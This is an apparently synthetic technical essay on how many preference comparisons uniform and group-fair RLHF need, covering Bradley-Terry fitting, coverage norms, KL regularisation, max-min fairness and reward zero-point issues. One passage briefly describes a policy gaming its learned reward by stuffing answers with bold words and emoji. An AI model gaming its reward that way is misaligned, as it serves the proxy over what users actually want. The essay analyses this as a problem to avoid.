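# How many preference samples group-fair RLHF needs compared with uniform RLHF

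## How uniform RLHF learns from comparisons, and how many it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that scores any response to any prompt, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. RLHF partly shapes the behaviour of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama.

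Uniform RLHF, the standard version, fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons and weights each comparison equally. This is reasonable if annotators differ only through mistakes and noise, but they also differ because they want different things. Let $N$ be the total number of comparisons, $N_u$ the number from group $u$, and $N_u/N$ that group's share. A group with a small share has little influence on a single reward model. Group-fair RLHF instead estimates what each group wants and trains one model that either serves the worst-off group as well as it can or guarantees a group some minimum. Several theorems quantify how many comparisons each approach needs. The number for uniform RLHF is the baseline, and it depends on conditions that people tend to leave out when they quote it.

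### A comparison as a noisy measurement

Nearly all the theory rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an annotator preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

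When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons.

To work out how many comparisons are needed, theorists also have to limit how complicated the reward can be. They usually assume a linear reward, $r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle$. Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a known list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, and $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ weights. The theorems assume that $\phi$ has length at most $L$ and $\theta$ has length at most $B$. In practice $\phi$ would come from a language model with its last layer removed and everything else frozen. Zhu,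 Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, acknowledge that keeping the features fixed is a simplification, because in OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, the features could keep changing while the reward model learned.

Maximum likelihood fitting then selects the $\theta$ that makes the observed choices most probable. For a linear reward, this is logistic regression on feature differences.

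The last step trains the language model, seen as a policy $\pi$ that assigns each response a probability. Its objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model as it stood before RLHF. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces, so the second term charges the policy for straying from where it began. Without that charge a policy can chase the flaws of the reward model. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a model that stuffs its answers with bold words and emoji because the learned reward happens to like them.

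For a known reward the best policy has a closed form, the Gibbs policy

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this back into the objective gives an identity that comes in useful twice below. Any other policy $\pi$ falls short of the best one by exactly

$$J(\pi_r) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r).$$

"Enough comparisons" usually means enough for an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the data, the trained policy has a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. The sample complexity is a number of comparisons that suffices for this guarantee. Determining whether fewer would also suffice requires a different kind of theorem, a lower bound. Without one, if the proven sufficient number is one million for method 1 and ten million for method 2, method 2 may need more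 data, or its proof may just be looser.

### How far off the fitted reward can be

Let $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i) - \phi(x_i,y_i')$ be the feature difference in the $i$-th comparison, and let $\Sigma = \frac1N\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ collect these differences into a matrix. Zhu and colleagues (whose analysis builds on earlier work on rankings) proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

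$$(\hat\theta - \theta^\star)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta^\star) \;\lesssim\; \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N}.$$

The left side is the mean squared error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the pairs that annotators compared. This error falls as $1/N$ and grows with the number of weights. The full statement adds a small multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix to $\Sigma$, in case $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and this adds a term $\lambda B^2$ to the right side.

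The proof is short enough to follow.

1. The logistic loss is curved. Its second derivative in any direction is at least $\gamma$ times what $\Sigma$ gives in that direction, where $\gamma$ is the smallest slope that the curve $\sigma$ can have over the possible reward differences.
2. At the true weights $\theta^\star$, the gradient of the loss is pure noise with mean zero. Measured in the right units, each of the $d$ directions contributes about $1/N$ to its squared size, and $\log(1/\delta)/N$ covers bad luck.
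3. The fitted weights have a loss no higher than the true ones. A curved function with a small gradient at $\theta^\star$ can only go that low close to $\theta^\star$, and solving the resulting inequality gives the bound.

The slope of the logistic curve at $t$ is $1/(2+e^{t}+e^{-t})$, which is why the lemma has $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{-LB} + e^{LB})$. When rewards are large, their differences can fall where the curve is nearly flat. If one response's reward is higher by 6, annotators choose it 99.8% of the time; if it is higher by 7, they choose it 99.9% of the time. A label hardly helps to tell these two cases apart, so estimating the size of a strong preference takes a huge number of labels.

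The statement should use $2LB$ in place of $LB$, because two feature vectors of length $L$ can differ by a vector of length $2L$, so reward differences can reach $2LB$. The proof in the appendix does use $2LB$, as does a later theorem in the same paper on rankings that the analyst splits into pairs. The version with $LB$ is correct only if no compared pair differs in reward by more than $LB$ under any admissible weights. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025), which contains the main sample-complexity theorem for group-fair RLHF, carries the $LB$ version over into its own bounds. The error matters little when rewards are small.

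### Why the best guess is not enough

A small average error on the compared pairs does not yet make a good policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, split the loss of a trained policy $\hat\pi$ against any competitor $\pi$ as follows, with $\hat r$ the reward that the training used and $r^\star$ the true one:

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r^\star - \hat r\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\hat r - r^\star\big].$$

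The term $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^\star - \hat r]$ is less of a problem, because the competitor $\pi$ is fixed in advance and over- and underestimates on its responses tend to cancel. They don't cancel in $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^\star]$, because training selected $\hat\pi$ for producing responses that score highly under $\hat r$. Among many responses that annotators rarely compared, some will get high scores by luck, and optimisation pushes $\hat\pi$ towards those responses.

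Zhu and colleagues built an example with four possible responses in which a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the dataset holds.

Pessimism solves this problem by scoring each policy by the lowest value that any $\theta$ within the confidence bound gives it. For a linear reward, this minimum is the estimated value minus a penalty. The penalty is the width of the confidence bound times a measure of how uncertain the data leave that policy's average features. With high probability the pessimistic score is below the policy's true value, so $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^\star]$ is at most zero and can be dropped from the bound on the loss. This leaves only the error on the competitor's responses, which is at most twice the competitor's penalty. In the four-response example, the loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks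 as $1/\sqrt N$.

Xiong and colleagues analyse two ways of doing this, subtracting either a single penalty for the whole policy or a separate penalty for each response. The single penalty gives the tighter bound because uncertainties in opposite directions cancel. The per-response penalty is more practical because it only changes the reward, so an ordinary training algorithm can use it. Language-model developers rarely use either in this exact form. Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty as a rough substitute, since it also keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover.

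### The count

Put the pieces together. With $C_\delta = (d + \log(1/\delta))/\gamma^2$, the bound of Xiong and colleagues becomes, up to constants,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C_\delta}{N}}\;\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \big\|\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi^\star}[\phi(x,y)] - \nu\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Here $\pi^\star$ is the best policy, $\nu$ is a fixed reference vector (usually the average features of the reference policy), and $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ stands for $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$. The number $\kappa$ is the coverage norm. Xiong and colleagues write the bound with the sum of the $z_iz_i^\top$ where $\Sigma$ has the average, which is why no $N$ appears in their formula. Setting the right side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives

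$$N_{\text{uniform}} = O\!\left(\frac{C_\delta\,\kappa^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Mukherjee and colleagues take this as the cost of uniform RLHF and set the extra cost of group fairness against it.

As an example, suppose there are $d=100$ features, $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\kappa = 1$, and every unknown constant is 1. Then $d+\log(1/\delta)$ is about 103, and the number of samples needed depends only on $\gamma$.

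| $LB$ | $1/\gamma$, as in the lemma | Comparisons | $1/\gamma$, as in the proof | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 270,000 | 9.5 | 930,000 |
| 3 | 22 | 5 million | 405 | 1.7 billion |

Nobody has worked out the constants, and a team that used the table to decide how much data to collect would probably collect far too much. But the table does show which inputs matter. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds 4% to the count, while halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by four. Tripling the bound on rewards multiplies it by 19 with the $\gamma$ of the lemma, and by about 1,800 with the $\gamma$ that the proof supports.

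Zhu and colleagues also proved a lower bound. With more than six features and enough data, no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times $\kappa\sqrt{d/N}$ on every problem with coverage norm up to $\kappa$. So a policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty needs on the order of $d\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case. The factor $1/\gamma^2$ does not appear in the lower bound, and may well be an artefact of assuming that every comparison is as uninformative as the most lopsided one could be.

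### Coverage

The example above set $\kappa=1$, and that assumption carries a lot of weight. The general inequality is

$$\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} \;\le\; \frac{\|v\|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, that is, the average squared feature difference in the direction that the comparisons explore least. Equality holds when $v$ points in that direction.

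Suppose one feature measures how formal a response is, and only one comparison in a hundred is between a formal response and an informal one, with a feature difference of 1. The eigenvalue for formality is then 0.01. If the best policy differs from the reference by one unit of formality, $\kappa$ is 10, $\kappa^2$ is 100, and the number of comparisons needed rises from 270,000 to 27 million. More are needed because 99 comparisons in a hundred contain no information about formality.

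If nobody compared a formal response with an informal one, the eigenvalue in the formality direction is zero. The matrix then has no inverse, so the theorems add $\lambda = 1/N$ to every eigenvalue. This makes $\kappa^2$ equal to $N$ in the formality direction. The bound $\sqrt{C_\delta/N}\,\kappa$ therefore equals $\sqrt{C_\delta}$ for every $N$, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

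In a remark, Mukherjee and colleagues mistakenly bound a coverage norm by $L$ multiplied by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue, and conclude that the norm is at most a constant. The correct bound is $L$ divided by that square root, and the norm can grow like $\sqrt N$. Their theorems do not depend on the remark because they keep the coverage norm as an explicit factor, but a reader who relies on the remark will assume good coverage without checking it.

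Even with good data, $\kappa = 1$ is optimistic. If features have length at most 1, their differences have length at most 2, so the 100 eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ add up to at most 4 and average at most 0.04. With perfectly even coverage, a target vector of length 1 then has $\kappa^2 \geq 25$, so the first entry of the table becomes at least 6.7 million. To get $\kappa = 1$ from evenly spread data, the average features of the best policy must lie within 0.2 of the reference vector. Zhao and colleagues observe more generally that the best design of comparisons brings their squared coverage coefficient down to order $d$. In the worst direction, the number of features therefore enters the sample count twice, through $C_\delta$ and through the coverage.

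The reference vector $\nu$ matters because without it, the coverage norm can be infinite even when the comparisons contain enough information to choose the better response. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them explores only the second coordinate, so the raw vector $(1,1)$ has an infinite coverage norm. Subtracting $\nu = (1,0)$ leaves $(0,1)$, which has norm 1. Mukherjee and colleagues leave out $\nu$ to simplify their presentation, so the coverage norm in their bounds can be unnecessarily large.

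### Does the KL penalty lower the count?

The rate $1/\varepsilon^2$ is standard in learning theory, but a better one is known for the objective that RLHF uses. Training with an estimated reward $\hat r$ produces the Gibbs policy for $\hat r$. By the identity from earlier, the loss of this policy is exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy for the true reward. A reward error of size $\Delta$ shifts log-probabilities by about $\Delta/\beta$, and the KL divergence between two nearby distributions grows with the square of such shifts, so the loss is of order $\Delta^2/\beta$. Since $\Delta^2$ falls as $1/N$, reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ comparisons.

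Zhao and colleagues turned this into a theorem (their $\eta$ is $1/\beta$). Their method collects comparisons in two stages. It first compares responses from the reference policy and trains a provisional policy on those comparisons. It then draws new responses from the provisional policy, has annotators compare them, and refits. The first stage needs on the order of $D^2/\beta^2$ comparisons, where $D$ is a coverage coefficient over all responses, and the second needs on the order of $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$. Both counts are also multiplied by $e^{B}$, where $B$ is now the largest possible reward, and by a factor for the complexity of the reward class, which is about $d$ for a linear reward. Coverage therefore affects only the first-stage term, whereas it multiplies the entire older bound.

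They also proved that, for $\varepsilon$ below 1/256 and $\beta$ below 1/4, the worst case needs at least the smaller of the two rates, $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ or $1/\varepsilon^2$, again times the complexity factor. The two rates are equal when $\varepsilon = \beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, they are therefore equal at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, while at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ rate requires a tenth as many samples.

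A fixed dataset does not provide the required fresh comparisons of the model's own responses. The evidence for fixed datasets comes from contextual bandits, a simpler setting in which the learner sees a noisy reward for each response instead of comparisons. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives a method that reaches the $1/\varepsilon$ rate even if the data cover only the best policy, and a matching lower bound. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise treats coverage of the best policy as both necessary and sufficient. In the 2025 result, the coverage coefficient multiplies the rate, and its only general upper bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ that bound is about 22,000, so poor coverage could far outweigh a tenfold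 saving in samples.

For uniform RLHF, $C_\delta\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are still sufficient, but probably more than necessary when $\varepsilon$ is well below $\beta$. All three papers treat a single reward. Using this count for uniform RLHF may therefore understate the share of the total samples that fairness adds.

### What the count converges to when groups disagree

Everything so far assumed one true $\theta^\star$ behind all the labels. If groups have different rewards, there is no such thing, and maximum likelihood settles on something else. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, the paper that brought the goal of serving the worst-off group into RLHF, showed what. Pooled labels follow the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by their shares, and the fitted model converges to that average. (Strictly, it converges to the closest Bradley-Terry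 model, since an average of several such models need not be one itself.)

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two parties of equal size and three alternatives. Party 1 assigns A, B and C the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and Party 2 assigns them 0, ½ and 1. When the comparisons are pooled, the labels for every pair split evenly, so the fitted reward is the same for all three alternatives and cannot identify B as the compromise. A tie-break or a sampling fluctuation may then select A or C, which gives one party a reward of 0. Someone who kept the party labels could learn both parties' rewards and choose B, which is worth ½ to each.

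In this example, the two parties' expected rewards add up to 1 under any policy, so answering A half the time and C half the time gives each party ½ on average, just as B does. B's only advantage is that neither party ever gets zero. Under a KL penalty, a flat reward leaves the policy at the reference. Pooling therefore does limited damage here when the parties have equal shares.

If party 1 instead supplies 90% of the comparisons and the rewards stay the same, the pooled annotators prefer A to C 68% of the time and A to B 60% of the time. Fitting a reward to infinitely many such labels, with each pair equally common, gives about 0.78 for A, 0.39 for B and 0 for C. This keeps party 1's ranking but shrinks the gaps by about a fifth. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the resulting policy answers A 98% of the time. Party 1's expected reward rises from 0.5 under the reference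 policy to 0.99, while party 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

Chakraborty and colleagues state the general result as an impossibility theorem. Define a group's alignment gap as the value of its own best policy minus the value of the pooled policy, both measured with that group's reward and the KL penalty. Their theorem reads

$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\tau\,(1-s_u)}{D^2}.$$

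Here $s_u$ is the group's share, $D$ now bounds the length of the features, $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and $L_\pi$ is $1/c$ if every policy gives every response a probability of at least $c$. $\tau$ measures how much the group's preferences differ from those of other groups. For another group $j$, $\tau$ is the total variation distance between the preferences of $u$ and $j$, minus the largest distance from $j$ to any group other than $u$. With only two groups, $\tau$ is the distance between them. The theorem assumes a linear reward, unlimited data, and a group for which $\tau$ is positive.

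The factor $1-s_u$ is central to the result, and the 90/10 example shows where it comes from. The two parties' probabilities on the pair A and C differ by 0.46. The pooled probability is 0.05 from the majority's and 0.42 from the minority's, and each distance is proportional to one minus that party's share.

The formula does not follow from the proof. The lemma behind it bounds the distance between reward parameters by a multiple of $\tau(1-s_u)$. The theorem needs the square of that distance, but the last line of the proof omits the square, which inflates the bound because $\tau(1-s_u)$ is below 1. The proof also ignores the normalising constant of the Gibbs policy, although two rewards that differ by the same amount for every response give the same policy. It takes the curvature of the objective to be 1 instead of $\beta$, and it divides by $L_\pi$ instead of $L_\pi^2$. A repaired bound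 is weaker and has $\tau^2(1-s_u)^2$ in place of $\tau(1-s_u)$.

The conclusion still holds because it follows directly from the identity at the start of the section. The gap equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the pooled policy from the group's own best policy. It is zero only if the two policies are the same, and it does not depend on $N$.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained single reward models on preferences from annotators simulated by GPT-4, some of whom wanted answers for a schoolchild and others for a PhD student. With equal numbers of both, the model predicted the two groups' preferences with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other two to one, accuracy for the minority dropped to 49%. It was 45% at six to one and 42% at ten to one, while accuracy for the majority stayed near 72%. The two groups must agree on many pairs, since no single model could be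 right about two-thirds of the time for groups with opposite tastes. The experiment didn't vary the amount of data at a fixed ratio, so it can't separate the lasting error from estimation error. But an accuracy below 50% suggests more than noise, because a model that had merely failed to learn the minority's taste would be right about half the time.

When groups disagree, $C_\delta\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ is at best the number of comparisons that brings a policy close to the pooled optimum. Formally, the theorem doesn't guarantee even that, because it assumes a single true reward. In the 90/10 example, a hundred times more data would still leave party 2 with about 0.01. A count for group-fair RLHF refers to a different policy, one that would give party 2 about 0.5, so a higher count would not mean that group-fair RLHF is slower to reach the same policy.

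## What group fairness asks of a policy

When groups disagree, someone has to decide what a single policy owes each of them, and more comparisons can't settle that. Most work on group-fair RLHF adopts the max-min objective, which scores a policy by its value to whichever group it serves worst:

$$J_{\text{MM}}(\pi) = \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

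where $r_u$ is the reward of group $u$. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it makes no difference whether it stands inside or outside the minimum.

Suppose one prompt has four possible responses, and two groups value them like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The groups rank the responses in opposite orders, and group 1 has the stronger preferences. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy always answers C, which gives each group a reward of 2. No random mixture of responses gives both groups more than 2. If group 1's reward has a weight of 1/4 and group 2's a weight of 3/4, the weighted averages for A, B, C and D are 1.6, 1.95, 2 and 1.8, so no mixture has a weighted average above 2. Any policy that gave both groups more than 2 would need a weighted average above 2.

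The same method works in general. The minimum over groups equals the minimum weighted average over all weights $w_u$ that are non-negative and add up to 1. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so the minimax theorem lets us choose the weights first. For fixed weights, the best policy is the Gibbs policy for the blended reward $\sum_u w_u r_u$. The max-min policy is the Gibbs policy for the weights that make the objective's maximum smallest. Only groups tied for worst-off can have a positive weight. In the example, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the weights are 22% and 78%. The policy answers C 59% of the time, B 25% and D 15%, and each group's expected reward is about 1.96. These weights depend on the rewards, the reference policy and $\beta$, but not on the groups' shares of the data, which uniform RLHF uses as its weights.

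### The MaxMin-RLHF algorithm

Chakraborty and colleagues pursue this objective with an algorithm called MaxMin-RLHF. Preference datasets often don't record which group an annotator belongs to, so the algorithm begins by sorting annotators. The developer picks the number of groups and supplies an initial reward model for each. A form of expectation-maximisation then alternates between two steps:

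1. For each annotator and each reward model, multiply together the probabilities that the model gives to the annotator's choices. Put the annotator in the group whose model gives the largest product.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of the annotators now in its group.

In a test with 60 simulated annotators, 30 from each of two groups, every annotator was in the right group after the fourth round. Mukherjee and colleagues assume the groups are known, so they don't need this stage.

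Policy training is also a loop. Each round estimates every group's average reward under the current policy, finds the lowest, and makes one update on that group's reward minus the KL penalty. The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Updating on the lowest group is a sensible way to raise the minimum, because wherever one group is strictly lowest, the slope of the minimum is that group's slope. Once two groups are nearly level, the updates switch between them, and each group's share of the updates acts roughly as its weight $w_u$.

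### The case for the worst-off, and the case for the average

Chakraborty and colleagues justify their approach with the egalitarian rule in Amartya Sen's work on social choice, under which society should maximise the minimum utility of all individuals. They point out that learning every group's reward perfectly would still leave the question of how one model should serve them all. The rule also has a practical advantage. It ignores each group's share of the comparisons, which often reflects whom a company happened to recruit, so a group doesn't count for more just because the company recruited more of its members.

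However, they apply Sen's rule to groups and still average within each group, so the rule does not protect a person who is badly served in a group that does well on average.

Defenders of the utilitarian average can appeal to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises for RLHF. Suppose that individual and social preferences over gambles both fit expected-utility theory, that social preferences treat people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities, up to a choice of scale and origin. A policy is a gamble over responses, so the theorem applies directly.

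Max-min violates the condition on society's preferences. If one response is worth 1 to party A and 0 to party B, and another is worth 0 to A and 1 to B, max-min scores both at 0, their value to the worst-off party. But it scores a coin toss between them at ½, because each party then expects ½. Nobody who maximises expected utility can strictly prefer a coin toss between two options they consider equally good. An egalitarian will answer that the coin toss is better because it gives both parties a chance. I find that answer stronger for language models than for one-off decisions, since a model answers similar prompts millions of times and each party gets its preferred response about half the time.

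Utilitarians also object that max-min can give up far more total reward than it gains. In the example, moving from A to C lowers the reward of each user in group 1 by 2 and raises that of each user in group 2 by only 1.2. If 99 of every 100 users belong to group 1, those 100 users lose 198 in total and gain 1.2, yet max-min still recommends the move. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) treats average utility as the natural goal.

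Brodkey and colleagues take the average over people, while Zhong and colleagues take it over parties, giving each party equal weight. The equal-weight average depends on how people are divided into parties. It selects A in the example, but if group 2 registers as three parties with identical preferences, it selects C. Max-min selects C in both cases.

### Other criteria in the same example

The Nash product multiplies the groups' expected rewards, so it penalises low values without looking only at the lowest. A protected minimum maximises one group's reward subject to a floor for another. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, study this version, with a KL penalty in the objective. Setting the floor for group 2 at 1.2 and leaving out all KL penalties, the example gives four different policies:

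| Criterion | Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | What a sample bound must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | A | 4 | 0.8 | Each group's error times its weight |
| Protected minimum | A or B, half each | 3.5 | 1.2 | Group 1's error for the objective, group 2's for the floor |
| Nash product | B | 3 | 1.6 | Each group's error relative to its reward |
| Max-min | C | 2 | 2 | The largest error of any group |

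The last column matters most when one group is small. Suppose we estimate each group's reward only from its own comparisons, with equally good coverage. The error for group $u$, which has a share $s_u$ of the data, is then of order $\sqrt{d/(s_uN)}$. If each group's share of users equals its share of the data, an average over users weights this error by $s_u$, so it contributes $\sqrt{s_u d/N}$. For a group with 1% of the data, that is $0.1\sqrt{d/N}$. Under max-min, the same group contributes $10\sqrt{d/N}$, because an error in one group's value can move the minimum by the full amount of the error.

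Zhong and colleagues prove the same rate for the average as for the worst-off party, and in both cases the smallest party's sample size sets the rate. This is consistent with the calculation because their average weights every party equally and their bound applies the worst-estimated party's error to all of them.

Two other methods also go by the name of group fairness but don't maximise anyone's reward in this sense.

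*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) minimises the largest training loss of any group. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and trains the policy on comparisons, treating $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. During training, groups with a high cumulative loss get more weight. The prompt also includes the group's label, so the policy can answer A to group 1 and D to group 2. With a flexible enough model, the groups no longer have to share a response, so they compete only for the model's limited capacity.

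A policy can serve a group well and still have a high loss on it if the group is close to indifferent, since nobody can predict near-coin-flips well. In the example, with all six pairs equally common, a perfect model has an average loss of 0.36 on group 1's choices and 0.60 on group 2's. The largest loss therefore can't go below 0.60, and any loss for group 1 under that level is equally acceptable. A model could shrink group 1's reward gaps to an eighth of their true size without raising the maximum. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, group 1's expected reward would then drop from 3.5 to 2.5. Brodkey and colleagues make the general objection that keeping the largest loss down doesn't bring the other groups close to their lowest possible losses. Ramesh and colleagues separately acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance. A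 sample bound for this criterion would have to control each group's average loss on the compared pairs. Turning that into a guarantee about rewards would also require the coverage conditions from uniform RLHF.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, constrain the reward model instead. Under their version of demographic parity, the probability that the model gives to the response people preferred must have the same average in every group. Their counterfactual fairness asks for this among people who share an unrestricted attribute such as age. Their equalised odds asks for it separately among pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly. (Equalised odds normally conditions on the true label, but here the true label is always "preferred".)

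In the example, a perfect reward model gives an average probability of 0.78 to group 1's choices and 0.59 to group 2's, so it violates parity by 0.19. A model that scores every response the same gives 0.5 to both and satisfies parity. The training objective also rewards accuracy, which rules out this useless model, but the parity constraint still favors predicting group 1's choices less confidently than the data justify. Even a reward model that is equally accurate for everyone does not determine which response the policy should give when the groups disagree.

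This criterion requires few samples because a bound only has to control one average per group. Choi and colleagues give a statistical term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. As they state it, the term doesn't grow with the number of features, which is surprising for a model fitted to the same data.

### The worst-off group need not be the minority

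Mukherjee and colleagues distinguish the group with the lowest expected reward, which they call the reward minority, from the group with the fewest annotations. Their motivating case is a group that is both. But which group has the lowest expected reward depends on the policy. It is group 2 if the policy answers A and group 1 if it answers D, regardless of which group supplied more comparisons.

The worst-off group may not be the minority. Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from experts, who find both available responses mediocre and value them at 1 and 0.5. The other 10% come from beginners, who value them at 3 and 4. The experts are worst-off under every policy, so the max-min policy gives the first response, which the experts prefer, although the beginners prefer the second.

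We therefore need a less accurate reward estimate for the minority. The beginners' reward exceeds the experts' by at least 2 under any policy, so an estimate that is off by less than 2 is enough to rule them out as the worst-off group. If the target accuracy for the experts is 0.1, the beginners' estimate can have 20 times the error. Because errors fall as $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, that takes about 1/400 as many comparisons, other things being equal. A bound that requires the same accuracy in every group overstates how many comparisons the beginners need.

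### The zero-point problem

The last example assumed that the beginners' 3 and the experts' 1 are on the same scale. Comparisons can't establish that, because adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. With a single reward this is harmless, because the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Under max-min it can change everything. Here is what happens in the four-response example when we add a constant to group 2's rewards and leave group 1's at 4, 3, 2 and 0:

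| Constant | Group 2's rewards for A, B, C, D | Worse off if all four are equally likely | Max-min response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | −1.6, −0.8, −0.4, 0 | Group 2 | D |
| 0 | 0.8, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 | Group 2 | C |
| 1.4 | 2.2, 3.0, 3.4, 3.8 | Group 1 | B |
| 3.2 | 4.0, 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 | Group 1 | A |

In every row, group 2 prefers D to A 83% of the time, and all the other choice probabilities are the same too, so no amount of preference data can distinguish the rows. Yet the recommended response changes with the constant, from group 2's favourite to group 1's, with mixtures in between. Until someone fixes the constant, max-min only rules out policies that could be improved for one group without making the other worse off. The constant may also vary from prompt to prompt, in which case only its average over prompts matters.

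*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), a paper on a different subject, distinguishes comparing people's levels of welfare, comparing the sizes of their gains and losses, and comparing each person's welfare with zero. A utilitarian sum needs only the sizes of gains and losses, so it selects A in all four rows. Max-min needs levels, and an absolute floor needs a meaningful zero for the protected group.

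The Nash product also requires a fixed zero point for rewards, because even adding the same constant to both groups' rewards can change which option it selects. Adding 20 to every reward in the original example makes the products 499.2 for A, 496.8 for B and 484 for C, so the choice moves from B to A. Zhong and colleagues add such a constant, $C_0$, to keep all values positive. They acknowledge that it cancels out of every comparison but can still change the best policy, and they make their guarantees conditional on it.

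The method of Ramesh and colleagues uses only reward differences, as does that of Choi and colleagues, so neither has this problem.

#### Does a linear reward fix the zero?

In the AAAI version of *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee and colleagues note that preference comparisons identify each group's reward only up to a constant that can differ between groups, but say that assuming a linear reward restricts the possible rewards enough to make groups comparable. Their September 2025 version made the same assumption without discussing comparability.

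The reply fails if the features can represent a constant. Suppose some vector $v$ satisfies $\langle \phi(x,y), v\rangle = 1$ for every prompt and response. Then $\theta_u + c\,v$ fits group $u$'s data exactly as well as $\theta_u$ but raises every reward by $c$. The bound on the length of $\theta$ limits $c$ but doesn't determine it. Sharing a representation doesn't determine it either. If we add a different multiple $b_k v$ to each of the $K$ shared directions, group $u$'s rewards rise by $\sum_k w_{uk} b_k$, where $w_{uk}$ here is the group's mixing weight on direction $k$. Groups with different mixing weights can therefore receive different constants.

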